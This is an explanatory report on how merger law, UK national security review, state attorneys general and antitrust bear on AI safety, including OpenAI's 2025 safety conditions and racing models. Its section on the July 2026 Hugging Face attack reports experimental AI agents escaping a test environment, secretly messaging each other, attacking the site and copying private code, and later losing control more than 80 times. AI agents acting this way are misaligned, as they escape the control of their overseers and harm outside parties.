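Arm, based in Cambridge, designs processors and licenses the designs to chip companies around the world, including Nvidia's competitors. In September 2020 Nvidia agreed to buy it from the Japanese investor SoftBank for up to $40 billion. The price included $12 billion in cash and $21.5 billion in Nvidia shares, according to the UK government's *Proposed acquisition of ARM Limited by NVIDIA Corporation*.

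On 19 April 2021 Oliver Dowden, then the minister for digital policy, intervened in the Nvidia–Arm deal on national security grounds under the Enterprise Act. According to the UK government's *Intervention notice given pursuant to section 42 of the Enterprise Act 2002*, he had only to believe that national security "is or may be" relevant. He did not need to estimate the danger or prove that stopping the deal would reduce it. The CMA's *NVIDIA / Arm merger inquiry* explains that the intervention also gave the minister, rather than the CMA, the final decision on the whole deal.

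The CMA then examined competition and whether merger law covered the deal, while government officials assessed the risk to national security. The CMA found possible harm in four markets, which SCL's *DCMS Secretary asks competition regulator to carry out further investigation* lists as data centres, connected devices, cars and gaming. Nvidia offered promises about its future conduct, but the CMA thought they would not solve the problem, according to Lewis Silkin's *Technology mergers set to be subject to increased scrutiny*.

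In November 2021 Dowden's successor, Nadine Dorries, ordered the CMA to carry out an in-depth review covering national security as well as competition. Dorries would have to accept the CMA's conclusion on competition but could reach her own on security. The UK government noted that she could consider only those two subjects in judging the public interest. If someone had objected that Nvidia would be careless about AI safety, the objection could have counted only as an argument about competition or national security.

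She never made the final decision, because Nvidia and SoftBank abandoned the deal on 8 February 2022, citing "significant regulatory challenges". The FTC had sued to block it two months earlier, the European Commission had begun an in-depth investigation, and China had not approved the purchase. Competition was probably the larger obstacle, since the FTC's lawsuit did not depend on national security. It is not known whether the British security concern alone would have stopped the deal.

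### What changed under the National Security and Investment Act

The UK moved national security reviews from merger law to the National Security and Investment Act 2021 five weeks before Nvidia abandoned its bid for Arm.

| | Merger law at the time of Nvidia–Arm | National Security and Investment Act, since January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The minister decided on competition and security together | The minister decides on security, and the CMA separately decides on competition |
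| Size of deal | Target's UK turnover above £1 million in some technology sectors, otherwise £70 million, or a 25% share of supply | No minimum turnover or market share |
| Assets and licences | Covered only if they amounted to an "enterprise" | Covered, including trade secrets, software and algorithms |
| Time limit for a completed deal | Usually four months after it became public | Six months after the minister learns of it, and usually no more than five years after it happens |

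The change made it harder to review some AI deals for competition. The £1 million threshold, which covered AI companies, had also applied to the CMA's competition reviews until Parliament abolished it when the new Act took effect. If it had still existed in 2024, Amazon's partnership with Anthropic would probably have met it, and the CMA would have had to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic.

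The Act allows security reviews of a much wider range of deals than merger control does. It uses the same idea of material influence, so a minister can examine a partnership that falls well short of a takeover. It can also apply to a foreign lab that supplies customers in Britain. The first deal that ministers blocked under the Act, in July 2022, involved no shares, only a licence that would have let a Chinese company use the University of Manchester's image-sensing technology. A minister could also examine the licence in a deal like Microsoft's with Inflection, but probably not the hiring alone, because employees are neither a company nor an asset.

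### Whether the Act could cover AI safety

The Act does not define national security, so ministers have wide discretion over what it includes. Theft of a model by a hostile state is the clearest case. Models that could help someone make a biological weapon or attack the power grid also seem to qualify. In February 2025, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on such dangers. A minister could also reasonably call loss of control of an advanced model a threat to the country, though that argument would be newer.

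Courts would probably give a minister considerable freedom. In 2024 the High Court rejected the investment firm LetterOne's challenge to an order to sell a British broadband company, and emphasised that ministers are better placed than judges to assess security risks.

The Act's main limit is that the risk must come from the change in control. Suppose a cloud provider buys a British lab and plans to close the team that checks whether its models can help with biological weapons. A minister could argue that the purchase endangers national security and make the buyer keep the team as a condition of approval. Unlike the CMA, the minister would not need to find harm to competition first. But the Act would not apply if the lab closed the team without a deal.

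The Act is also poorly suited to addressing most harm to users. A companion chatbot that gives teenagers bad advice can seriously harm them without threatening national security, so a deal like Google's with Character.AI would raise few questions under the Act.

A company could not use the Act to get an anticompetitive merger approved simply by arguing that it would make AI safer. The minister's job is to prevent risks that a deal creates, and the CMA would still decide on competition. The one exception is that a minister who has reviewed a deal under the Act can order the CMA to act, or not to act, where this is necessary to protect national security. In principle, the minister could use this power to allow a merger because blocking it would be dangerous, for example if a failing lab would otherwise have to sell its models to a hostile buyer.

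## The safety conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California made OpenAI's restructuring conditional on promises about safety. No competition authority is publicly known to have done this for a large AI transaction. The attorneys general could do so because OpenAI began as a charity. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. From 2019 a for-profit business controlled by the nonprofit raised money from investors such as Microsoft.

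In 2024 OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of that business and turn it into a public benefit corporation, which pursues a stated public purpose alongside profit. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI's were "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied on a state law that lets him supervise charitable assets, including those that out-of-state nonprofits hold in California. Both officials can also enforce antitrust law, but neither used it here.

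Under pressure from Delaware and California, OpenAI agreed in 2025 to keep its nonprofit in control. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, then issued a statement of no objection, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* with OpenAI (California Department of Justice, 2025).

### What OpenAI promised

The main safety conditions are nearly the same in both states:

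- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. These powers come from a special class of shares. The company also needs the nonprofit's approval to change its mission or sell the business.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest".
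- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. It oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models, and it can demand precautions or halt a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. A contract must also give it an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings. Within a year, one more person had to serve only on the nonprofit's board.
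- The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or a weakening of its special shares. It must also warn California of material changes to the committee's authority. Delaware gets advance notice of significant governance changes.

The company must also publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission, and its senior staff must be available to meet California officials every quarter. California's agreement has no end date, and neither side can end it alone.

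### How the conditions would work in a disputed release

Suppose OpenAI's managers want to release a model that is very good at breaking into computer networks. It scores just below the company's threshold for holding a model back, and a competitor is about to release a similar model. Kolter learns of the plan at a board meeting, and the committee demands two more months of testing.

The managers can't overrule the committee by pointing to the threshold, and the company's directors can't object that a delay would cost shareholders money. But the directors could argue that the mission favours a release, because the model would help defenders find security holes or because humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead of a less careful competitor. A director who mainly wanted the revenue could make the same argument, and a court would have trouble telling the difference. The duty to consider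 only the mission therefore limits the reasons directors can give more than it limits their decisions.

If the company released the model anyway, the nonprofit could sue to enforce the committee's contract, or it could replace the company's directors. But nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sat on the company's board in late 2026, so they would be deciding whether to sue a company they direct or dismiss themselves from its board.

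OpenAI does not need either state's approval to release a model, and it does not have to notify them in advance. California might learn of the dispute at a quarterly meeting or from the press. If OpenAI had ignored the committee, California could go to the San Francisco Superior Court, which hears disputes under the agreement. Its case would be much weaker if the committee had approved a reckless release, because OpenAI promised that the committee would have the power to stop a model, not that it would use that power well.

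The 21-day notice gives California officials time to study a change and prepare a lawsuit, but it does not let them veto the change. The nonprofit must pay the reasonable costs of the experts who help them.

### Microsoft's terms

Microsoft (2025) published new terms with OpenAI on the day Delaware announced its decision. The companies changed those terms again six months later (Microsoft, 2026).

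| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's stake | About 27%, worth about $135 billion | Still a major shareholder |
| Licence to models and products | Until 2032, including models built after AGI | Until 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Access to confidential research | Until a panel verifies AGI, or 2030 if sooner | Not mentioned |
| Cloud | OpenAI buys another $250 billion of Microsoft's services, and Microsoft keeps some exclusive rights | OpenAI may use any cloud, but its products normally launch first on Microsoft's |
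| OpenAI's payments from revenue | Until a panel verifies AGI | Until 2030, with a cap, whatever the state of the technology |
| Microsoft's own AGI work | Allowed | Not mentioned |

Microsoft's stake was slightly larger than the nonprofit's, which Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) put at about 26%. But Microsoft cannot appoint any of the company's directors, so it has no direct vote on a disputed release. The states did not describe the nonprofit's power to remove directors as exclusive, so other shareholders may also have some power to remove them.

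Microsoft has a strong financial interest in releases. Lu (2026) reports in *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* that Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from its agreements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, perhaps 70% of its AI revenue.

The access terms probably matter most for safety. Microsoft is not a party to California's agreement, and under the October terms its research rights extended to models that OpenAI intended only for internal use. Microsoft might therefore have kept its rights to a model even if the committee halted its release. The published terms mention "appropriate safety guardrails" only for models built after AGI, and do not describe them. The full contract may close this gap, but the possibility is worth taking seriously because Microsoft had already tested an early GPT-4 without the approval of the companies' joint safety board.

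The October terms limited the computing power of Microsoft's models if it used OpenAI's technology in its own AGI work before anyone had declared AGI. Those limits were far above the size of the leading systems of the time. Lu reports that Microsoft released seven models of its own in June 2026. Microsoft's directors have no duty like the one OpenAI's directors owe to OpenAI's mission.

If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, the expert panel would check the claim, but the published terms did not require the panel to assess whether the system was safe. Confirmation would end OpenAI's payments and Microsoft's access to research, so OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had a reason to disagree.

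Willison (2026) traced the clause through the companies' announcements and notes that in February the companies described the AGI process as unchanged. In April they made the payments independent of technical progress and did not mention the panel. The new payment terms may help safety a little, since OpenAI can now discuss how capable a model is without affecting what it owes Microsoft.

The April rule that products normally launch first on Microsoft's cloud could make staged release harder, and so could the parity term in the FTC's study.

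### The Musk trial and the committee's record

Elon Musk, who co-founded and helped fund OpenAI, had sued it, Sam Altman and Microsoft over the move away from the nonprofit. According to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, he wanted the court to dismantle the for-profit business and send up to $150 billion to the nonprofit. A victory could have undone the structure the two states had just approved.

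In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed, so neither decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose (Fortune, 2026). The claim that Microsoft had aided the breach failed for the same reason, according to the Daily Journal. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

The trial produced the best public evidence on the conditions. Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. He said there had been no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that considers the restructuring a major loss for the public, counts this as compliance.

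This testimony weakens an objection that the campaigner Robert Weissman made to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) when the deal was announced. He called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. But the coalition could not establish when or why the committee used its main powers. The committee has had those powers since September 2024, so the states may have preserved a working safeguard without adding much to it.

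OpenAI met the condition requiring a second nonprofit-only director in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, calls this the bare minimum because nine directors still owe duties to both organisations. Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The agreement gave the nonprofit the final say on safety, but at the trial Bret Taylor, the chair of both boards, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

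### The Hugging Face attack

The most serious test of these conditions came in July 2026, when unreleased experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a model-sharing site that Nvidia later agreed to buy. Not For Private Gain, drawing largely on OpenAI's reports, describes about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated but found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 joined the attack, and some copied private code.

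OpenAI's staff had warnings. On 27 June they linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests three days later.

The power to halt releases did not help here because nobody was trying to release the models. But the committee's oversight also covers development, and the directors' duty applies to all safety and security questions. Nobody has said publicly whether OpenAI told the committee about the earlier warnings. If it did not, the problem was how information reached the committee, which stronger legal powers would not have fixed.

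### What the states did next

California opened an investigation in September and then served OpenAI with a subpoena, as Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Delaware served its own subpoena, as Baker (2026) reports in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. In November, California sued both the company and the nonprofit that was supposed to oversee it.

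In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested dangerous models without proper supervision. He says the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also says it answered his subpoenas with little more than public information. If that is true, the regular meetings in the 2025 agreement had not given him the information he needed.

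Bonta brought the case under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, and the complaint's introduction does not mention the 2025 agreement. The unfair competition law, despite its name, covers unlawful and deceptive business practices generally. California could have brought much the same case against a lab that had never been a charity. Proving that a company made misleading statements is probably also easier than proving that its directors secretly put profit ahead of the mission.

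### Whether an antitrust authority could impose similar conditions

Jennings and Bonta were protecting a charitable mission that already included safety. An antitrust authority has no such mission to protect, and if it wins a contested case in the US, the remedy has to address the harm to competition. Judge Mehta rejected even a duty to report AI investments because it had no relationship to Google's violation.

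Some of OpenAI's conditions could meet that test in the right case. Suppose a cloud provider buys a lab, and the DOJ proves that the provider would withhold the lab's models from rival clouds. A court could in principle order the provider to leave release decisions to an independent board, an arrangement similar to the nonprofit's control of OpenAI. If the DOJ proved that the deal would end competition over safety, the court could also require the lab to keep its testing team. But a judge might well prefer to block the deal, because someone would have to supervise these conditions for years.

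A committee with power to halt releases for the public's protection would be much harder to justify on competition grounds. Halting a model gives customers less choice, so it would do nothing to restore competition. A rule requiring directors to consider only a safety mission has the same problem.

In *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a court-approved settlement can go further than a judge could after a trial, as long as it falls within the general scope of the case and furthers the aims of the law behind the complaint. A judge has to find that a DOJ merger settlement is in the public interest, while the FTC can settle without going to court. In 2025 the FTC let the advertising group Omnicom buy its rival Interpublic on condition that Omnicom did not join boycotts of publishers over their politics. The FTC justified this condition as a way to prevent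 collusion between advertising firms. It would need a similar link to competition to justify a safety condition.

The authority also needs a credible threat to sue. The attorneys general had one because OpenAI was changing who controlled charitable assets. An antitrust agency that finds no harm to competition has little leverage, even if it is worried about safety.

The CMA's remedies have the same limit. However, a British minister could use the National Security and Investment Act to require a committee with power over releases, if the change of control created a security risk that the committee would reduce.

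## Whether blocking integration raises or lowers AI risk

Delaware and California could attach safety conditions to OpenAI's restructuring without deciding whether AI is safer when labs and their suppliers stay separate. A competition authority affects whether they stay separate whenever it blocks or clears a deal, even if it considers only competition.

People who worry about large-scale AI risk disagree about whether blocking integration would reduce it. Some think a race among many labs makes each one skimp on testing, so they want labs to combine. Others want labs that no cloud provider or chipmaker controls, because when the two companies are independent, the lab can refuse its partner's deadline and the partner can object to a reckless release.

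### The racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a mathematical version of the argument for fewer labs. In its model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

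A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, which happens at

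$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose complete safety. The risk of disaster, 1 − *s*, rises with the number of teams, because a team that seldom wins has little to lose by making its own AI more dangerous. The risk also rises with enmity, because losing is then worse for a team. It falls as μ grows, because skill then decides the race and a team gains little by dropping precautions.

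The table uses the model's formulas with μ = 2, which means the gap between the best and worst possible teams is twice what a team can gain by abandoning safety. The percentages illustrate the model and are not forecasts.

| Risk of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five teams, enmity of 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
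| Four teams, enmity of 1 | 50% | 60% | 61% |
| Five teams, enmity of 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Here, halving enmity reduces the risk much more than merging two of the five teams. Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because teams can tell when they need to gamble, and a team that knows it is weak drops precautions to make up for it. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows, which is very few if the runner-up is close.

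But Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With μ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the formulas give a risk of 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and five teams are less likely than two to be all weak. When enmity is low and skill matters little, it can also be safer for all teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

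*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model assumes a disaster hurts all teams equally. That assumption fits an engineered epidemic better than a chatbot that harms its own users. If a rival's failure left a lab unharmed, the lab would lose less by coming second and would have less reason to race.

The prospect of a bigger disaster does not necessarily make labs more careful. In the model from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), competitors deploy early however large the shared catastrophe would be. The intuition is that if a lab expects its rival to deploy anyway, waiting would not spare it from the catastrophe.

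### How partnerships fit the model

A deal reduces the number of teams building frontier models only if it ends one of their projects. Google and Amazon kept building their own models while they invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft returned to building frontier models after reportedly cutting back. If a chipmaker with no frontier model buys a lab, the number of teams stays the same. So most of the vertical deals since 2023 have probably done little to reduce the number of competing teams.

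Blocking a partnership could reduce the number of teams if the lab then ran out of money. Anthropic predicted something like this when it warned that, without Google's investment, only the largest technology companies would dominate the frontier. Having fewer teams would harm competition, but in the racing model it would usually lower the risk. However, the model assumes that all teams are equally willing to gamble, and the risk could rise instead if the lab that dropped out was the most careful one.

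Partnerships may have more effect on enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggested reducing it by building trust, sharing technology, agreeing on common aims or merging projects. Felstead cites their model in arguing that labs should cooperate on safety. A company that owns part of a lab loses less when the lab wins, but the lab usually owns no part of the company, so its enmity may not change. The partners may also compete harder against everyone else because together they have more money.

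The partnership terms that the FTC's staff described gave cloud providers information about their partner labs' revenue, plans and technology. In the model, knowing a rival's capability usually raises the risk. A provider that learned its partner was two months from a much better AI model might shorten testing of its own. Labs already learn a good deal about each other from public releases, so a partnership probably reveals most about unreleased models.

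The model covers only information about capability. Sharing a method that stops an AI system from helping with weapons, by contrast, should make both partners safer. In practice, information about safety is hard to separate from information about capability. If a lab warns its partner that its new AI system can break into a bank's network, it also reveals how advanced that system is. An outside tester could reduce this problem by keeping the results private and telling each lab only what it needs to fix.

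### How a stake changes the incentive to test

In an illustrative example, a technology company that builds its own models could earn an extra $100 million by skipping a month of testing and launching early, and $60 million of that would come from a rival lab's profits. If the company has no stake in the lab, it gains the full $100 million. With a 14% stake, it bears 14% of the lab's loss, or $8.4 million, so it gains $91.6 million. If it owns the whole lab, the $60 million only moves from one part of its business to another, so it gains $40 million.

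A stake the size of Google's in Anthropic would therefore hardly reduce the company's temptation to rush, while full ownership would remove 60% of it. But ownership also changes how the company views rushing by the lab. Suppose the lab, rather than the company, skips the month of testing and earns an extra $100 million, $60 million of it at the company's expense.

| Company's stake in the lab | Company's gain if it skips a month of testing | Company's gain if the lab skips a month |
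|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | −$60 million |
| 14% | $91.6 million | −$46 million |
| 100% | $40 million | $40 million |

A company with no stake in the lab loses $60 million from the lab's early launch, so it has a strong reason to complain, whereas a full owner, the only party that could have stopped the launch, profits from it.

The example omits the cost of an accident, which could be far more than $100 million, and the response of other labs, which might cut testing to catch up. It also omits contracts between the company and the lab. If the lab's lost sales cost the company $10 million in cloud profit, that loss would discourage the company from rushing more than its 14% stake does. The stake also does not reduce what the lab gains by rushing.

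A more serious omission is that some customers pay for safety. If hospitals switch to whichever model makes fewer dosing errors, a company can win business by testing for an extra month, but it gains less if that business comes from a lab it owns. Common ownership therefore weakens competition on safety for the same reason that it weakens the temptation to rush. The lost competition probably matters more for harm to users, which customers can often notice, while the weaker temptation to rush probably matters more for large-scale risk, which customers mostly can't notice.

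### Testing, security and responsibility under one owner

A cloud provider could give a lab most of the same help with testing under a contract as it could by owning the lab. Felstead lists several ways for labs to cooperate, including attacking each other's models to find flaws, reporting near misses and sharing computing power for safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. Six large developers, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google, belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body with an information-sharing agreement. The forum has published few details of how the sharing works.

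Common ownership also affects the risk of model theft. A large company can usually afford better security, but a single break-in may expose more. Suppose a cloud provider and a separate lab each face an independent 5% chance a year of having their best model stolen. The provider then buys the lab and stores both models in one better-protected system. The yearly chance of a break-in falls to 4%, but a thief who gets in takes both models.

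Combining the companies lowers the chance that at least one model is stolen from 9.75% to 4%, but raises the chance that both are stolen from 0.25% to 4%. If one stolen model is enough for a devastating attack, the combined company is safer. Keeping the companies separate matters more when the remaining model could help with the defence.

A single owner would also find it harder to shift blame, and could not split responsibility as Google's deal with Character.AI did. But liability would only weakly deter even the richest owner from risking a catastrophe, because the damage could exceed everything the company is worth. A government might also hesitate to shut down a company whose cloud runs government services.

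### Independent checks and the freedom to refuse

The main safety argument for blocking integration is that separate companies can check each other and say no. Such checks can be weak. Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 without approval from its joint safety board with OpenAI. Separate ownership also doesn't free a lab from its contracts. A lab that depends on one company for computing power, or must launch on its partner's cloud at the same time as on its own service, may find it hard to resist a deadline.

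A separate lab can refuse an early launch more easily than a subsidiary can. A parent company can replace a subsidiary's managers the same day they refuse. A partner has to sue or threaten worse terms at contract renewal, which can take months. The lab might use that time to finish its tests or find another supplier.

Outside inspectors could provide a check that depends less on who owns the lab. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of independent evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees. The team is to verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Such a team could do the same work at a lab that Amazon or Google owned. However, a new owner could end a voluntary arrangement,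 so a legal requirement would be more dependable.

### Less money and computing power

Blocking a deal might also slow the race by keeping money and computing power from a lab. Amodei argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models are advanced enough for researchers to learn from them what goes wrong. But blocking one investment would slow progress at the frontier only if the lab was among the leaders and could not find the money elsewhere. Anthropic's fundraising since Google avoided a forced sale suggests that a leading lab can usually find other investors.

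Labs with less computing power may not use it more safely. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models labs that split their spending between safety and performance. In this model, when the labs are alike, raising the price of computing power improves safety only if extra spending raises performance faster than it raises safety. Otherwise, a policy meant to slow the race between labs could make them less safe.

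### Why one company can slow down when two cannot

US law treats a decision to slow down differently depending on who owns the labs. In *Copperweld Corp. v. Independence Tube Corp.* (1984), a jury had found that a parent company and its subsidiary conspired against a new competitor. The Supreme Court held that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire under section 1 of the Sherman Act, because they share the same interests and are controlled by one owner.

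If Google owned all of Anthropic, it could order Anthropic to hold back a model for six months, and section 1 would not apply. But Google owns only about 14%, so the same plan would be an agreement between competitors. The Court left open how to treat partly owned subsidiaries, but a small non-voting stake is very different from the situation it described.

Labs could not easily escape section 1 by setting up a joint company to manage the slowdown. In *American Needle v. National Football League* (2010), the Court held that section 1 still applied to football teams when they licensed their trademarks through a company they jointly owned, because each team had its own interests.

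US law therefore gives labs that want to slow down together a reason to merge. But a merger of two frontier labs would be hard to get past the FTC or the DOJ, and the companies could not defend it by arguing that less competition is safer. A cloud provider's purchase of a lab might be easier to clear, but it does less to reduce the number of competing labs. In either case, the merged company could slow only its own work.

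In its charter, which Felstead quotes, OpenAI promises something close to a merger. If a safety-conscious project with good values is close to building AGI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI could stop competing on its own initiative, but if the two labs negotiated the arrangement, a rival or a customer could challenge it under section 1.

ChatGPT users also sued Microsoft over its vertical partnership with OpenAI, claiming that Microsoft had undermined the lab by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud. A federal judge in California dismissed their antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

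### The subscribers' lawsuit

In *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed on 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down. They want an injunction and triple damages, Stan reports. They argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

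The subscribers accept that a company may slow down on its own. They object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and their lead lawyer warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements control safety.

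Individual restraint is hard to rely on because, as in the racing model, a lab that slows down alone may lose to a less careful one. In July 2026, senior employees of several labs signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs cite that statement as an early sign of the agreement.

The complaint presents Amodei's September essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. Stan also reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. That work could help the plaintiffs more than the public exchange does if it included limits on training as well as joint testing.

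### The debate over an antitrust waiver

In his essay, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". By October, Law360 was reporting that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

Critics suspect the companies of protecting themselves from competition. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said companies seeking both regulation and an exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", Godoy reported. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely but notes that Anthropic is currently winning it. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and suggest another way to organise safety talks.

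The suspicion is reasonable, since a limit on progress tends to favour whoever is ahead when it starts. But a slowdown that helps the leader may still reduce risk.

Most of the antitrust experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the DOJ tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. One warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another objected to asking the agencies to weigh lost competition against safety, partly because *Professional Engineers* arguably rules it out.

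The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs already have more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests. This is probably true of testing and incident reports. Felstead would reply that the mere possibility of an antitrust case can deter labs, even if their fears are unfounded. A business review letter would reassure labs about DOJ enforcement but would not bind private plaintiffs, so it could not have prevented the subscribers' suit.

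Congress could offer more protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already spares registered research ventures from triple damages, and Felstead proposes new laws modelled on such frameworks. A legal limit on pace would go further, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would let the government block risky training and require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next. Ownership would matter less under such a law, because it would bind independent labs and subsidiaries alike. But President Trump had rejected the September calls for regulation.

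### What competition did to hospital deaths

No one has measured whether AI mergers cause or prevent deaths. Hospitals provide better evidence on competition and safety because they count deaths and governments have changed how much hospitals compete.

In 2006 the English National Health Service began letting patients choose among hospitals for planned treatment. The government fixed prices, so hospitals had to attract patients through quality or shorter waits. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared hospitals with many nearby competitors to hospitals with few, before and after the reform. If competition mattered, results should have improved more where patients had more choice.

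A hospital market that was 10% less concentrated had about 3% fewer deaths within 30 days of a heart attack, at no extra cost. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper, Gibbons, Jones and McGuire, 2011) used a similar design and found that heart-attack death rates fell about 0.3 percentage points a year faster for each standard deviation of additional competition, which is roughly the difference between a typical area and a clearly more competitive one.

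Pollock and colleagues objected in *The Lancet* in 2011 that people having heart attacks don't choose their hospital. The economists had used heart attacks partly for that reason, since a hospital cannot improve its figures by attracting healthier patients if patients don't choose where they go. They thought competition for planned operations had improved the management of whole hospitals. Bloom, Propper, Seiler and Van Reenen (2015) found that English hospitals with more rivals were better managed, which supports this explanation. But heart-attack treatment was changing quickly at the time, and some of the gain may have come from new techniques that reached competitive areas sooner.

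An earlier reform had the opposite effect. In the 1990s, English hospitals negotiated prices with the health authorities and family doctors who bought their services. These buyers could see prices and waiting times but had little information about death rates. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008) found that hospitals facing more competition shortened their waits, but more of their heart-attack patients died.

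For large-scale risk, the AI market looks more like the hospital market under the 1990s reform, because customers can compare price and speed but know little about that risk and have little reason to pay to reduce it. Hospitals, however, do not compete for a single enormous prize. For user harm, the 2006 reform is a better guide. It suggests that competition is more likely to help if buyers have reliable measures of safety.

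Hospital mergers in England also show that combining organisations does not reliably improve them. About half of England's general hospitals merged between 1997 and 2006. Gaynor, Laudicella and Propper (2012) found little evidence that care or finances improved afterward.

These studies all cover hospitals that competed or merged with each other, whereas most of the AI deals joined a lab to a supplier. A study of American kidney dialysis clinics gives closer evidence on the effect of a new owner. Eliason, Heebsh, McDevitt and Roberts (2020) examined more than 1,200 purchases of independent clinics by large chains. The clinics adopted their buyers' practices, such as replacing skilled nurses with less skilled technicians, and patients' survival rates fell. Increased market power could not explain the decline, so a merger review that looked only at competition would have missed its cause. A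 cloud provider that bought a lab could likewise change how the lab tests its models, even if the lab had as many rivals as before.
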